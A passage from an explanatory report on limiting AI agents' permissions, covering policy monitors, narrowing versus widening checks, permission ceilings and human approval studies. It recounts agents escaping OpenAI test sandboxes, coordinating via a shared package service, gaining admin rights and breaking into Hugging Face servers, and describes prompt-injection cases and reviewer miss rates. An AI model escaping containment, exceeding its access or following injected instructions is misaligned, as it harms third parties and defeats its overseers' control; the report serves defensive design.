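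The drawback is that the owner has to configure every service separately and can use only the permissions each one offers. Some services can't limit a credential to one branch or one customer. Each service also has information about only its own part of the task. The code host can't detect that the text in a new file came from a confidential document stored elsewhere, so the owner still needs limits on the agent's own machine.

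### When the agent can only ask

If the build agent can edit the file that lists its permitted packages, a rule against changing the list works only if the agent cooperates. If the supervisor holds the list, the agent can only request a change, and someone else decides whether to make it. The owner may still grant some kinds of request automatically.

Published security guarantees assume that the policy is out of the agent's reach. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a monitor called Forge, which records which events may have influenced which others and checks each action against logical rules before it happens. One of their examples stops an agent from sending out secrets under the influence of untrusted text:

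Tainted(e) if e is untrusted input, or if e depends on an earlier event e′ and Tainted(e′)

HasSecret(e) if e is sensitive input, or if e depends on an earlier event e′ and HasSecret(e′)

Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)

Suppose an agent reads a hostile document, then a confidential file, and then tries to email a stranger. The email depends on both earlier events, so Forge blocks it, whatever the agent's reasons.

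Palumbo and colleagues exclude from their guarantee any policy that authorises actions which could compromise the trusted components, including changes to the policy itself. Suppose the policy contains the three rules above but also lets the agent edit the policy file. The agent can delete the third rule and then send the email that rule had blocked. The secret leaks even though the monitor has worked correctly at every step.

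Airlock makes the same assumption. The user has to define the policy before the agent exists, and the monitor accepts policies only from inside the supervisor's machine.

This exclusion doesn't prove that every change by an agent is dangerous. An agent that could only add denials to Forge's rules could block useful work, but it couldn't allow the email.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is the best-documented test so far of whether limits outside a very capable agent can hold it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe what happened.

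OpenAI was training and testing models in isolated containers. Many of the containers had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service that did. For the tests of hacking ability, OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that protect its public products so it could measure what the models could do. It also wasn't running its monitors of the models' reasoning on those tests.

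In May, agents began leaving notes for one another in the package service. OpenAI had given them a shared credential that could write there, so they didn't need a security flaw to do this. By late May they had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service, and in June they gained administrator rights over it.

A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and decided they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI took the service offline only after the agents' traffic caused an outage on July 4. It then blocked the flaws it knew about and rebuilt the service. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents were reaching the internet again.

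On July 9, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls, which sat outside that machine, blocked the connection. The agent then got out through the package service.

While looking for answers to their test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and changed its security boundary by setting up new public entry points, which may have exposed part of the internal network to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

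Much of this began with tasks that the agents couldn't complete. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident.

OpenAI concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and that owners need several independent ones. For example, if three controls each have a 10% chance of failing during a month of tests and fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If all three depend on a service that has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that they all fail together is at least 10%. At OpenAI, the separation between agents and the block on internet access both depended on the package service.

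Since the incident, OpenAI has removed that service from the research environment and required a small virtual machine for every workload there. It has also built network controls intended to keep working even if an agent takes over one workload or supporting service.

The weaker kinds of control would have helped too. In a later test, models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the monitoring.

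### Whether capable agents will break any boundary

A pessimist can reasonably conclude that limits outside the agent only delay it. The agents found previously unknown flaws, shared them, and found new ones after OpenAI fixed the first. More capable models will presumably do this faster.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) is scathing about OpenAI's response. Staff saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the company acted only when the service crashed, and then rebuilt the machine without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. A more careful company might have contained the same agents, but carelessness at one company in one summer isn't the whole explanation. Green also mentions similar incidents at Anthropic, and a later one at OpenAI in which an agent used the internet's name-lookup system to reach an outside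 chatbot.

Willison (2026) quotes Green's observation that agents in separate sandboxes changed what other agents did by leaving instructions in a shared package store. Green worries that the same behaviour could support a worm, a malicious program that spreads from one machine to the next, if the agents shared email or a company's chat system instead.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the incident shows incomplete mediation, not that containment is impossible, because OpenAI's checks didn't cover the package service's own requests. The events of July 9 support this, since the check that did exist held against an agent in full control of its virtual machine.

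The reply still leaves much unproved. The agents used the package service to get around the network controls, and they also took over the service itself. Anderson required a monitor to be tamper-proof as well as unavoidable, and sending every request through a checkpoint won't help if agents can take over the checkpoint. The paper acknowledges that a complete boundary is hard to build, particularly when it depends on large general-purpose services.

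Anyone can describe an escape afterwards as a gap in mediation, but an owner can't use that description to determine whether the next boundary has a gap. Better evidence would be a boundary that lets capable agents do useful work and withstands a long attack by them. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to attack its isolation continuously, which could eventually provide such evidence, but its August account includes no results.

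Airlock alone probably wouldn't have prevented the incident, because the package service would have been an approved destination and Airlock's guarantees exclude misuse of approved services. A rule that allowed only downloads might have stopped agents from leaving some of their notes, but it wouldn't necessarily have stopped a download request that exploited a flaw in the service.

The build agent's owner can remove this route by copying the 400 approved packages from the registry in the earlier example into a read-only store with no internet access. A hijacked agent that broke into the store would find only packages it could already download and no connection to the outside. The drawback is that the agent can't get any other package until someone adds it.

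## Deciding which permission changes an agent may make alone

When a supervisor outside the agent's control holds the policy, the agent can only ask for changes. Few owners want to review every request, so the supervisor needs a rule for which changes to apply automatically. A common proposal lets an agent give up permissions on its own but requires approval for it to gain any. This rule takes some care to apply because a single edit can remove one permission and add another.

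### Comparing two policies

Let A(P) be the set of actions that policy P permits. A change from P to a new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where ⊆ means that the second set contains everything in the first. Any other change is a widening. If the build agent swaps one of its two package servers for a third, it still has two, but the change is a widening because the agent can now reach a server it couldn't reach before. A change that removes fifty permissions and adds one is also a widening.

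Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built this test into a system that checks an agent's tool calls. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on the call's arguments. The system works in a loop:

1. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the first policy.
2. When the agent makes a tool call, Progent checks the rules that forbid calls to that tool and then the rules that allow them. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.
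3. After the call, a model judges whether the policy might need an update. It reads the call but not the result, so hostile text in that result can't sway this judgement.
4. If an update might be needed, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy.
5. A program compares the two policies. It applies a narrowing at once and sends a widening to an approver, which can be a person or an automatic setting.

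In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy lets the agent search only for that email. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read emails, look up Slack details and send Slack messages. This widens the agent's permissions, and the approver accepts it. The agent then learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the model restricts Slack messages to that recipient. Progent applies this change without asking because it narrows the agent's permissions.

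One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model follows it and proposes adding a tool to send email, the comparison flags another widening of the agent's permissions. The approver can refuse, and the agent can still post its summary. But the comparison flags the Slack tools in the same way, so only the approver can tell which tools the user wanted.

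The comparison uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. For each tool, it looks for arguments v such that

P′ allows the call with arguments v, and P does not

If no such arguments exist for any tool, the change is a narrowing. Suppose the build agent's old policy allows downloads of up to 100 megabytes from two servers, and the new one allows up to 200 megabytes from one of them. The new policy lists fewer servers, but the solver can find a call that only the new policy allows, such as a 150-megabyte download from the remaining server, so the change is a widening. Because the solver works on the rules as formulas, it doesn't need to list every possible call. Solvers sometimes fail to find an answer, particularly with complicated text patterns, and it is then safest to treat the change as a widening.

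Many products have no formal policy to compare, so they need a cruder test. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which agents help scientists run computing workflows. By default, an agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. It must always ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because that could change its own permission settings. This rule will interrupt some harmless edits, but nobody has to work out what each edit would do.

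Progent's comparison also covers only the rules, not everything a permitted action can cause. If the policy lets the build agent edit and run tests, the agent can write a test that does something new without changing A(P).

### What Progent's tests measured

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two prompt injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

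In these tests, the approver accepted every widening of permissions. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user, so the main results measure how well Progent works when nobody enforces its approval requirement. They also compared three other settings on AgentDojo.

| Setting | Narrowing | Widening | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 39.9% |
| First policy only | Never happens | Never happens | 2.5% |
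| Deny every widening | Automatic | Refused | Slightly under 1.0% |
| Accept every widening | Automatic | Accepted | 1.0% |
| Human review | Automatic | A person decides | 0% |

Attack success fell by 38.9 percentage points, and 37.4 of those came from the first policy, which was written before the agent read anything hostile. On AgentDojo, updating the policy added little security, and refusing changes that would widen it added even less. The benchmark is poorly suited to showing a larger effect because so few of its tasks require a new plan or policy.

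The 0% for human review assumes a security-conscious reviewer who refuses unrestricted access to sensitive tools and rejects malicious addresses. Real users may do worse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants set most of their rules to "ask", then approved many actions that went beyond their original requests.

Shi and colleagues also report that only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo widened the agent's permissions. Many tasks could still need approval, because one task can involve many updates. If an agent updated its policy ten times per task and each update independently had a 6% chance of widening its permissions, 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%, of tasks would need at least one approval. The 6% figure may also be low because the researchers allowed harmless read-only tools from the start.

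The agent and the policy writer both used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is much easier to hijack than current ones. Progent also helped models that are harder to hijack, cutting the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent.

Harder tests have since given worse results. *Trident* (2026), which presents a rival system, introduces a benchmark called ReplanInject. In 43 of its 45 tasks, the agent must read untrusted content to learn part of its task, and that content contains the attack. When every proposed widening of permissions was accepted, attacks on Progent succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs, depending on the model. A perfectly attentive reviewer would not have stopped them all, because in 5.8% to 11.9% of runs the attack succeeded without any approval request that named the attacker's target. For example, a rule that allows email to any address would allow email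 to the attacker without listing the attacker's address.

Progent also made between 1.06 and 1.62 approval requests per attacked run on AgentDojo and up to 3.29 on ReplanInject, more than one might expect from the 6% figure.

These results bear on the complaint by Xiang and colleagues that hostile text can steer Progent's policy updates. Xiang and colleagues cite the Progent paper under its original 2025 title, and Shi and colleagues have since revised and renamed it. In the current version, the model that drafts a new policy still reads the raw result of the tool call, so an attacker can influence what it proposes, but the solver stops any widening from taking effect without approval. That solves the problem for an owner who refuses widenings or reviews them well, but not for one who accepts them all.

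### A ceiling that no evidence can raise

An approver who makes enough mistakes can let an agent accumulate any permission at all. Zhang and Zhang would prevent this by having the user fix a ceiling, B, when granting the agent its authority. At each moment t, the system proposes a set of permissions, and the monitor keeps only those that fall under the ceiling:

P_t = P_proposed ∩ B

The agent can give up permissions freely. To gain one or swap one for another, it must meet a condition in the grant, such as a passing test or a person's signature. No evidence can change B itself, which only a new grant from the user can replace.

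Suppose the build agent starts with permission to edit its branch and run tests. Its ceiling also includes downloading packages from the registry. After the build fails, the agent proposes this set:

P_proposed = {edit branch, run tests, download from registry, deploy to production}

B = {edit branch, run tests, download from registry}

P_t = {edit branch, run tests, download from registry}

Access to the package registry would widen the agent's permissions, so the agent gets it only if it meets the grant's condition, which might be a record from the build server that a package is missing. The agent can't give itself permission to deploy to production alone, whatever evidence it offers.

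As with Parkinson and colleagues' envelope, the owner should assume that a hijacked agent will hold every permission under the ceiling, at least if it can produce the required evidence itself. Requiring evidence may still reduce how much authority an uncompromised agent usually holds. But evidence accumulates during a session, so the active permissions tend to rise to the ceiling and stay there. Zhang and Zhang suggest letting permissions lapse after a period without use. An agent can regain them the same way it first got them, so this reduces its usual access but not its maximum access.

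A grant also includes a *transition envelope*, a list of the kinds of change in the agent or its situation that leave the grant valid. Suppose the build agent's envelope covers edits to its notes but not a change of model. If the vendor switches the agent to another model, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, because the user approved the agent with its old model. The monitor does this even though the agent's permissions haven't changed and are all under the ceiling.

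The envelope has to stay fixed for the life of the grant. If it shrank whenever the agent gave up authority, a change that was acceptable when it happened could later count as a violation. The agent could then lose its whole grant because it had given up a permission.

### What the ceiling guarantees

Zhang and Zhang prove what they call *non-amplification*: however the agent changes, every protected effect it produces lies under at least one ceiling that the user issued. For an action a_t taken when the agent and its surroundings are in state S_t, the proof is a chain of inclusions:

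Eff(S_t, a_t) ⊆ Req(a_t) ⊆ P_t ⊆ B

Eff is the set of effects the action really has, and Req is the set of effects the monitor believes the agent is requesting. Each link depends on something the owner has to get right:

- *Eff ⊆ Req* holds if the monitor's description of the request covers everything the action will do.
- *Req ⊆ P_t* holds because the monitor admits only requests within the active permissions.
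- *P_t ⊆ B* holds because the monitor removes everything above the ceiling. Subagents must stay under a ceiling too.

The chain applies to every effect only if all protected actions pass through the monitor and the agent cannot control the monitor.

The proof is short because these assumptions supply most of the argument, and the first link is the hardest to secure. In Zhang and Zhang's example, the harness loads a new network tool without telling the monitor. The agent then runs the project's tests so that their output goes to an outside server. The monitor receives only a request to run tests, which the grant permits, so it allows the request. The agent can repeat this any number of times, although the ceiling never included network access.

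The theorem also applies to each effect separately. An agent can stay under the ceiling when it reads a secret and when it sends a message, yet leak the secret by doing both, so the owner still needs to limit the flow of information. Zhang and Zhang haven't tested their design on working agents, and they offer no general method for choosing B, which guarantees little if it is high and interrupts useful work if it is low.

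*AgentBetta* (2026) puts a similar limit on an agent that adjusts its configuration to each task. The agent can predict that it will need a permission, but it can gain only those in a set that someone else has defined. The paper's tests don't show how much this limit helps, because all the agents compared ran behind the same enforcement layer, which stopped every prohibited action.

### Predicting where a series of changes leads

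In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no program can determine, for every system, whether a series of permission changes could ever grant a dangerous permission. A more flexible alternative to a fixed ceiling, letting the agent make any change that seems harmless, would depend on such a check.

They described permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might access, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands change the table. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, can add or delete rights, rows and columns. They asked whether any series of commands could put a particular right into a cell that didn't already contain it.

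A person can often answer this by hand for a small system. Suppose project maintainers can appoint reviewers, and reviewers can give any account permission to deploy. Together, these rules let an agent with maintainer rights appoint itself a reviewer and then give itself permission to deploy, even though neither rule mentions agents or looks dangerous alone.

To show that no method works in every case, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman built a computer out of permissions. Their proof imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape:

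1. Each square of the tape becomes a row and a column in the table, and a right in the cell where they meet records the symbol on that square.
2. Other rights record the order of the squares, the machine's position and its current state.
3. Each instruction of the machine becomes a command that changes these rights. If the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new row and column.
4. The right in question appears only if the machine reaches its final state.

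A program that could always determine whether the right will appear could therefore always determine whether a Turing machine will reach its final state. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve problems of this kind in general.

A program can always find the answer if each command makes only one elementary change to the table, or if no command can create new users, programs or objects. In the second case, the table has a finite number of possible states, but that number can still be enormous. With 5 users, 10 objects and 4 rights, there are 200 possible entries, each present or absent, which makes 2²⁰⁰ or about 10⁶⁰ possible tables. Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder showed in 1977 that there is a fast test for a more restricted scheme, in which users can only take and grant rights along existing links. Harrison and Ruzzo proved in 1978 that forbidding deletion alone does not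 guarantee that a program can find the answer.

Agents that can create subagents, accounts and credentials are closer to the general case than to the restricted ones. The result doesn't rule out checking a particular company's setup. It also doesn't affect Progent's comparison, which covers only two existing policies, not what might follow from them. With a fixed ceiling, the owner doesn't need to predict where changes might lead, because no series of changes can add a permission outside B.

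Zhang and Zhang face a related limit. An agent with a shell can run any program, so there is no general way to compute exactly which effects it could reach. They suggest that the monitor overestimate those effects, so that it sometimes suspends a harmless grant but doesn't miss a dangerous effect.

### Trident's layered policies

Trident, published in November 2026, writes its policies before the agent reads any untrusted content. It divides the agent's work among three language models. One plans the work but never reads untrusted text, another reads that text but has no permissions, and a third writes the policies using only trusted inputs. A monitor, which contains no model, checks what each produces.

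Suppose an employee's manager forwards an email from a caterer, and the employee tells the agent to do what it asks and pay from the team account. Three policies limit what the agent can do:

- The *root policy*, which an administrator writes, applies to every task. In this example, it allows payments of up to $5,000 to any of three vendors on file. Neither the agent nor the employee can change it.
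- The *task ceiling* narrows the root policy for this task. It allows one payment.
- The *task policy* covers what the agent may do now. At first it includes no payments, because the agent hasn't yet identified the vendor.

The agent gets permission to pay from a template, which is a rule with a blank in it. The template permits one payment to an account whose number comes from a vendor record on file. When the agent looks up the caterer's record, the monitor fills in the blank with the account number. If an attacker adds new bank details to the email, a payment to that account fails because its number came from the email.

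Strictly, filling in the blank widens the task policy. The monitor allows it without asking because it has already checked, at the start, that every way of filling the blank stays under the task ceiling. It also checks the policies themselves, using A(P) for the calls a policy allows and L(P) for the sequences of calls it allows:

A(P_task) ⊆ A(P_ceiling) ⊆ A(P_root)

L(P_task) ⊆ L(P_ceiling) ⊆ L(P_root)

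The check on sequences catches widenings that a comparison of single calls would miss. Suppose the build agent may publish its branch only after the tests pass, and a new policy lets it publish at any time. Both policies allow the same two calls, running the tests and publishing, so A(P) stays the same, but L(P) grows because the agent can now publish without testing. The check is also needed to catch an increase in the number of payments an agent may make, since each payment may be acceptable alone.

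If the agent proposes a call that the root policy allows but the task policies don't, such as a second payment to the caterer for a damaged dish, the employee can approve that exact call once. The employee can also ask for a new rule, which takes effect after the monitor checks it against the root policy and the employee confirms it. Both the approval and the new rule can exceed the task ceiling but not the root policy.

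| | Progent | Zhang and Zhang | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model that writes policies reads | The user's request and raw tool results | Not specified | Trusted inputs only |
| How the agent gains a permission during a task | Someone or something approves it | It meets a condition in the grant | A template prepared in advance, a one-time approval or a rule the user confirms |
| Limit that no approval can exceed | Fixed rules, if an organisation writes them | The ceiling, until the user issues a new grant | The root policy |

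Trident also limits how much untrusted text can influence the plan. The planner can submit queries with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email contains an invoice. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit of an influence budget β, and a choice among three vendors uses log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits. A second budget, σ, covers information the planner gets from failed or refused calls. With everything else fixed, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) observable courses of action. The researchers proved this limit and the guarantee about the root policy, and checked both proofs by computer for a formal model of the monitor.

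The bound is loose in practice. The median run on ReplanInject used at least 19 bits of influence and 5 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Budgets of that size would still allow 2²⁴ (about 17 million) courses of action, and one of them might be harmful. The budgets in the main tests were set too high to stop anything, so those results come from the policies, the separation of the models and the user's reviews.

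No attack in ReplanInject succeeded against Trident when the simulated user refused every request that named the attacker's target, and at most 4.8% succeeded when the user approved every request. Trident completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack, compared with 34% to 69% for Progent. It asked for approval about once per run and, with GPT-4.1, cost 3.8 times as much as Progent.

It completed only 22% to 41% of tasks under attack when the untrusted content determined which actions to take. Most of the successful attacks also came from these tasks, because the attacker's action looked like one more item on the list. The researchers avoided the newest models, which resist the benchmark's attacks too well to show what a defence adds.

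### Whether giving up a permission is always safe

Shi and colleagues call narrowing safe because it only removes permissions. Operating systems have relied on the same idea for years, and several let an ordinary program restrict itself without an administrator's help.

- *seccomp*, a Linux feature, lets a program limit which requests it can make to the kernel. The program can add further filters later but can't remove any, and the programs it starts inherit them.
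- *Landlock*, added to Linux in 2021, does the same for access to files and some network connections. Each new set of rules can only tighten the earlier ones.
- *pledge*, from the operating system OpenBSD, lets a program declare which kinds of operation it will need. It can later shorten the list but not extend it, and the system normally kills a program that breaks its promise.

An agent's harness could use these features to make a reduction in the agent's permissions permanent for a session, but it has to check whether the restrictions also apply to programs the agent starts. Under pledge, a new program starts without restrictions unless its parent has set some for it.

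On Linux, an ordinary program must set a flag called *no_new_privs* before it can restrict itself with seccomp or Landlock. The flag can't be unset, and it prevents the program and anything it starts from gaining extra privileges by launching a more powerful program.

In 2000, a flaw in the Linux kernel let an ordinary user gain full administrator rights, known as root, by taking one privilege away from a program. The mail program sendmail started with root's rights and gave them up before it did work for an ordinary user. Linux had recently divided those rights into separate privileges called capabilities, and the flaw let a user start sendmail without the capability it needed to give up root completely. Sendmail's attempt to give up its rights appeared to succeed, but the program could still regain them, which the user could exploit. Linux's developers fixed the kernel, and sendmail's developers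 added a check for the flaw.

Agents can depend on a permission in the same way. Suppose the build agent creates a temporary credential that it must revoke at the end of the session. Before then, it drops its permission to revoke credentials because the repair doesn't seem to need it. A(P) has shrunk, so the change passes the test as a narrowing, but the credential stays valid after the session ends. Dropping permission to undo a half-finished deployment, delete a temporary copy of private data or write to the audit log causes the same problem.

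The narrowing test also doesn't account for harm from inaction. If an agent responsible for restarting a payment service after crashes gave up its permission to do so, the next crash would leave customers unable to pay until someone noticed. A hijacked agent might give up the permission on purpose.

If other people or programs share the policy, an agent that tightens it can restrict them too. It could remove the security team's access just before an attack, or block the address where a monitor sends its alerts. Because deny rules take precedence in Claude Code, a deny rule in a project's shared settings could also stop colleagues' agents from working. A change to a shared policy needs a separate comparison for each person or program it affects, and the agent should be able to narrow only its own permissions.

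Owners can deal with the agent's own essential permissions by setting a floor as well as a ceiling. If F is a set of permissions the agent must always keep, and F ⊆ B, the monitor can compute

P_t = (P_proposed ∩ B) ∪ F

The result is still under the ceiling, so Zhang and Zhang's chain of inclusions holds. A hijacked agent will have every permission in the floor F, so the floor should contain only permissions that an attacker could do little harm with. The build agent's floor could let it add entries to the audit log and revoke its own credentials, but not change old entries or revoke anyone else's credentials.

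Even harmlessly narrowing an agent's permissions can create work later. Restoring a permission counts as a widening, so an agent that gives up too much will soon have to ask for some of it back. An attacker could exploit this by getting the agent to drop a permission and then request a slightly broader one, which a busy approver may mistake for the original.

### What the build agent may change alone

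The supervisor can use a ceiling, a floor and a comparison of both calls and sequences to sort the build agent's requests without judging the agent's reasons.

| Requested change | Result of the comparison | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an unused package server | Narrowing | The supervisor applies it |
| Replace one package server with another under the ceiling | Widening | An approver decides |
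| Add the registry, which is under the ceiling | Widening | The supervisor applies it if it meets a condition the owner set in advance, and otherwise an approver decides |
| Publish the branch before the tests pass | Same calls, but new sequences, so a widening | An approver decides |
| Deploy to production | Outside the ceiling | The supervisor refuses, and only a new grant from the user can allow it |
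| Stop writing to the audit log | Narrowing, but below the floor | The supervisor refuses |
| Add a deny rule to settings that colleagues share | Narrowing, but it affects other people | The owner of the shared settings decides |

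## Approving wider permissions

The package registry is within the build agent's ceiling, so an approver can grant the agent access to it. The ceiling limits the damage from a wrong decision. Within that limit, the outcome depends on who the approver is, what information they get and exactly what their approval permits. Wang and colleagues compared 21 agent products and found some form of approval during a task in 15 of them.

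### From request to expiry

A request for wider permissions can follow this path:

1. The agent names the permission it wants, gives a reason and proposes a duration. For example, it asks to download packages from the registry for 30 minutes because the build is missing one.
2. The supervisor, which the agent can't control, works out the difference between the current policy and the proposed one. It rejects anything above the ceiling.
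3. The supervisor describes that difference to the approver from its own records and adds the agent's reason, labelled as the agent's.
4. The approver accepts or refuses. If nobody answers by a deadline, the request counts as refused.
5. The monitor checks that the change is still the one the approver accepted, and applies it.
6. When the time is up, the monitor restores the earlier policy, even if the agent hasn't finished.

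*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system that treats silence as refusal, as in step 4. If silence counted as consent, an agent could get a permission by asking while its owner was asleep.

The supervisor has to write the description because a compromised agent can ask for one thing and describe another. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to email a report to the user's boss with a blind copy to an attacker. The agent describes the email accurately except for the copy. The paper tested 15 language models as approvers of this request. All 15 approved it when they read the agent's description, and all refused it when they read one that trusted software had built from the actual email.

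The answer must also come through a channel that the agent can't write to. If the approver types "yes" in the agent's chat window, anyone who can post there can approve the request, possibly including the agent.

### Four kinds of approver

| Approver | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | Requests the owner can describe in advance, such as packages on a list | It can't tell whether an unforeseen request fits the task |
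| Another model | Frequent requests that depend on context | Attackers can mislead it, and its answers vary |
| A person | Requests that depend on what the user wants | People get tired and often lack the facts |
| Two parties | Rare requests that could do serious harm | It is slow, and adds little if both make the same mistakes |

Fixed rules are the cheapest and most consistent option. Jing compared a rule-based gate, which had no model fees, with three commercial models, which cost an average of $0.22 per decision. When Jing gave a model the same case five times, its answers agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. An owner should therefore use a rule wherever one fits and escalate only the rest.

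### A model that judges only the change

Xiang and colleagues argue that some of the remaining decisions need a learned model, but that the system must restrict what the model reads and decides. In their billing example, a rule can compare the service's old and new addresses, but it can't easily determine whether the new one adds a risky source of data. They compare this to image recognition, where programmers can define an edge by its pixel values but can't write a rule for recognising a cat.

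Their judge therefore sees only a structured record and the proposed change, and decides only whether the task justifies that change.

Xiang and colleagues would still use rules where they suffice, such as blocking every instruction that comes from outside or requiring the user's confirmation. Where rules would cause too many interruptions, a model can predict, before the agent opens a page, whether that kind of page should contain instructions. A software library's "get started" page should, but a sales record probably shouldn't, so the system would reject any instruction in the record.

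Wang and colleagues object that using one language model to guard another is circular, because a trick that fools the agent may also fool the judge. They add that judges trained for a narrow task become much less accurate outside it. Xiang and colleagues accept that a learned judge gives no formal guarantee, but reply that human assistants also fall for phishing emails, yet avoid following obviously malicious instructions.

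Restricting the judge's input appears to help a great deal. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, 15 models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's own account and 98% when they read the trusted description. With the trusted description, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material. The attacks relied on a false description of the action, so they didn't test whether hostile text could reach the judge through the structured record.

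A good reviewer can still miss attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to find weaknesses in the model that reviews Claude Code's actions in auto mode. Anthropic reports that the model missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. At 7%, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Anthropic warns that the 7% applies to deliberately difficult attacks, not to ordinary use.

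An attacker can also influence a structured record without writing any of its text. Xiang and colleagues point out that in DRIFT, a rival system that removes malicious text, an attacker may still mislead the judge by steering the agent's steps. Their own design seems open to the same problem. If an attacker adds a malicious package to the project's list of requirements, the record will correctly show that a package is missing.

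### What people approve

Experiments that include requests people should refuse are more informative than the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its task. One group decided on every action and approved 40% of the out-of-task ones. For a second group, a model let some harmless actions through and asked about the rest. That group approved 46% of the out-of-task actions, so fewer prompts didn't make people stricter. A third group first wrote standing rules, which settled some of the out-of-task actions, and then approved 67% of those that still reached them.

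Many of these actions looked helpful. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Depending on the group, people approved reading private messages in 35% to 74% of their decisions.

Professional developers are often careless too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was only slightly lower among careful code reviewers (61%) than among other developers (67%). Requests for access to the internet or outside services, which the build agent is requesting, were the type most often approved this way, at 36%.

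Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but a survey can't establish the cause.

People who do look at a request may check only part of it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how 107 software practitioners say they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. Only 32% said they check which file a request names. Most said they are more careful with requests to write, delete or gain privileges (77%) and with unexpected requests (64%). A request to download a package after a failed build is neither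 destructive nor surprising, so it will probably get less attention.

People also pay less attention as they see more prompts. In Anthropic's trial with paid testers, they stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so people protecting their own systems might do better.

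Even an attentive person may lack the information needed to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of the 290 reports it examines. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts.

### Which screens help

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless unless the approver knows what happened earlier. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send that report to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the approver can spot the problem only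 by learning what went into the file.

They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
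| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The best approval screen shows the user's restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It links the attachment's origin to the recorded events but leaves the approver to judge whether sending the file breaks the restriction.

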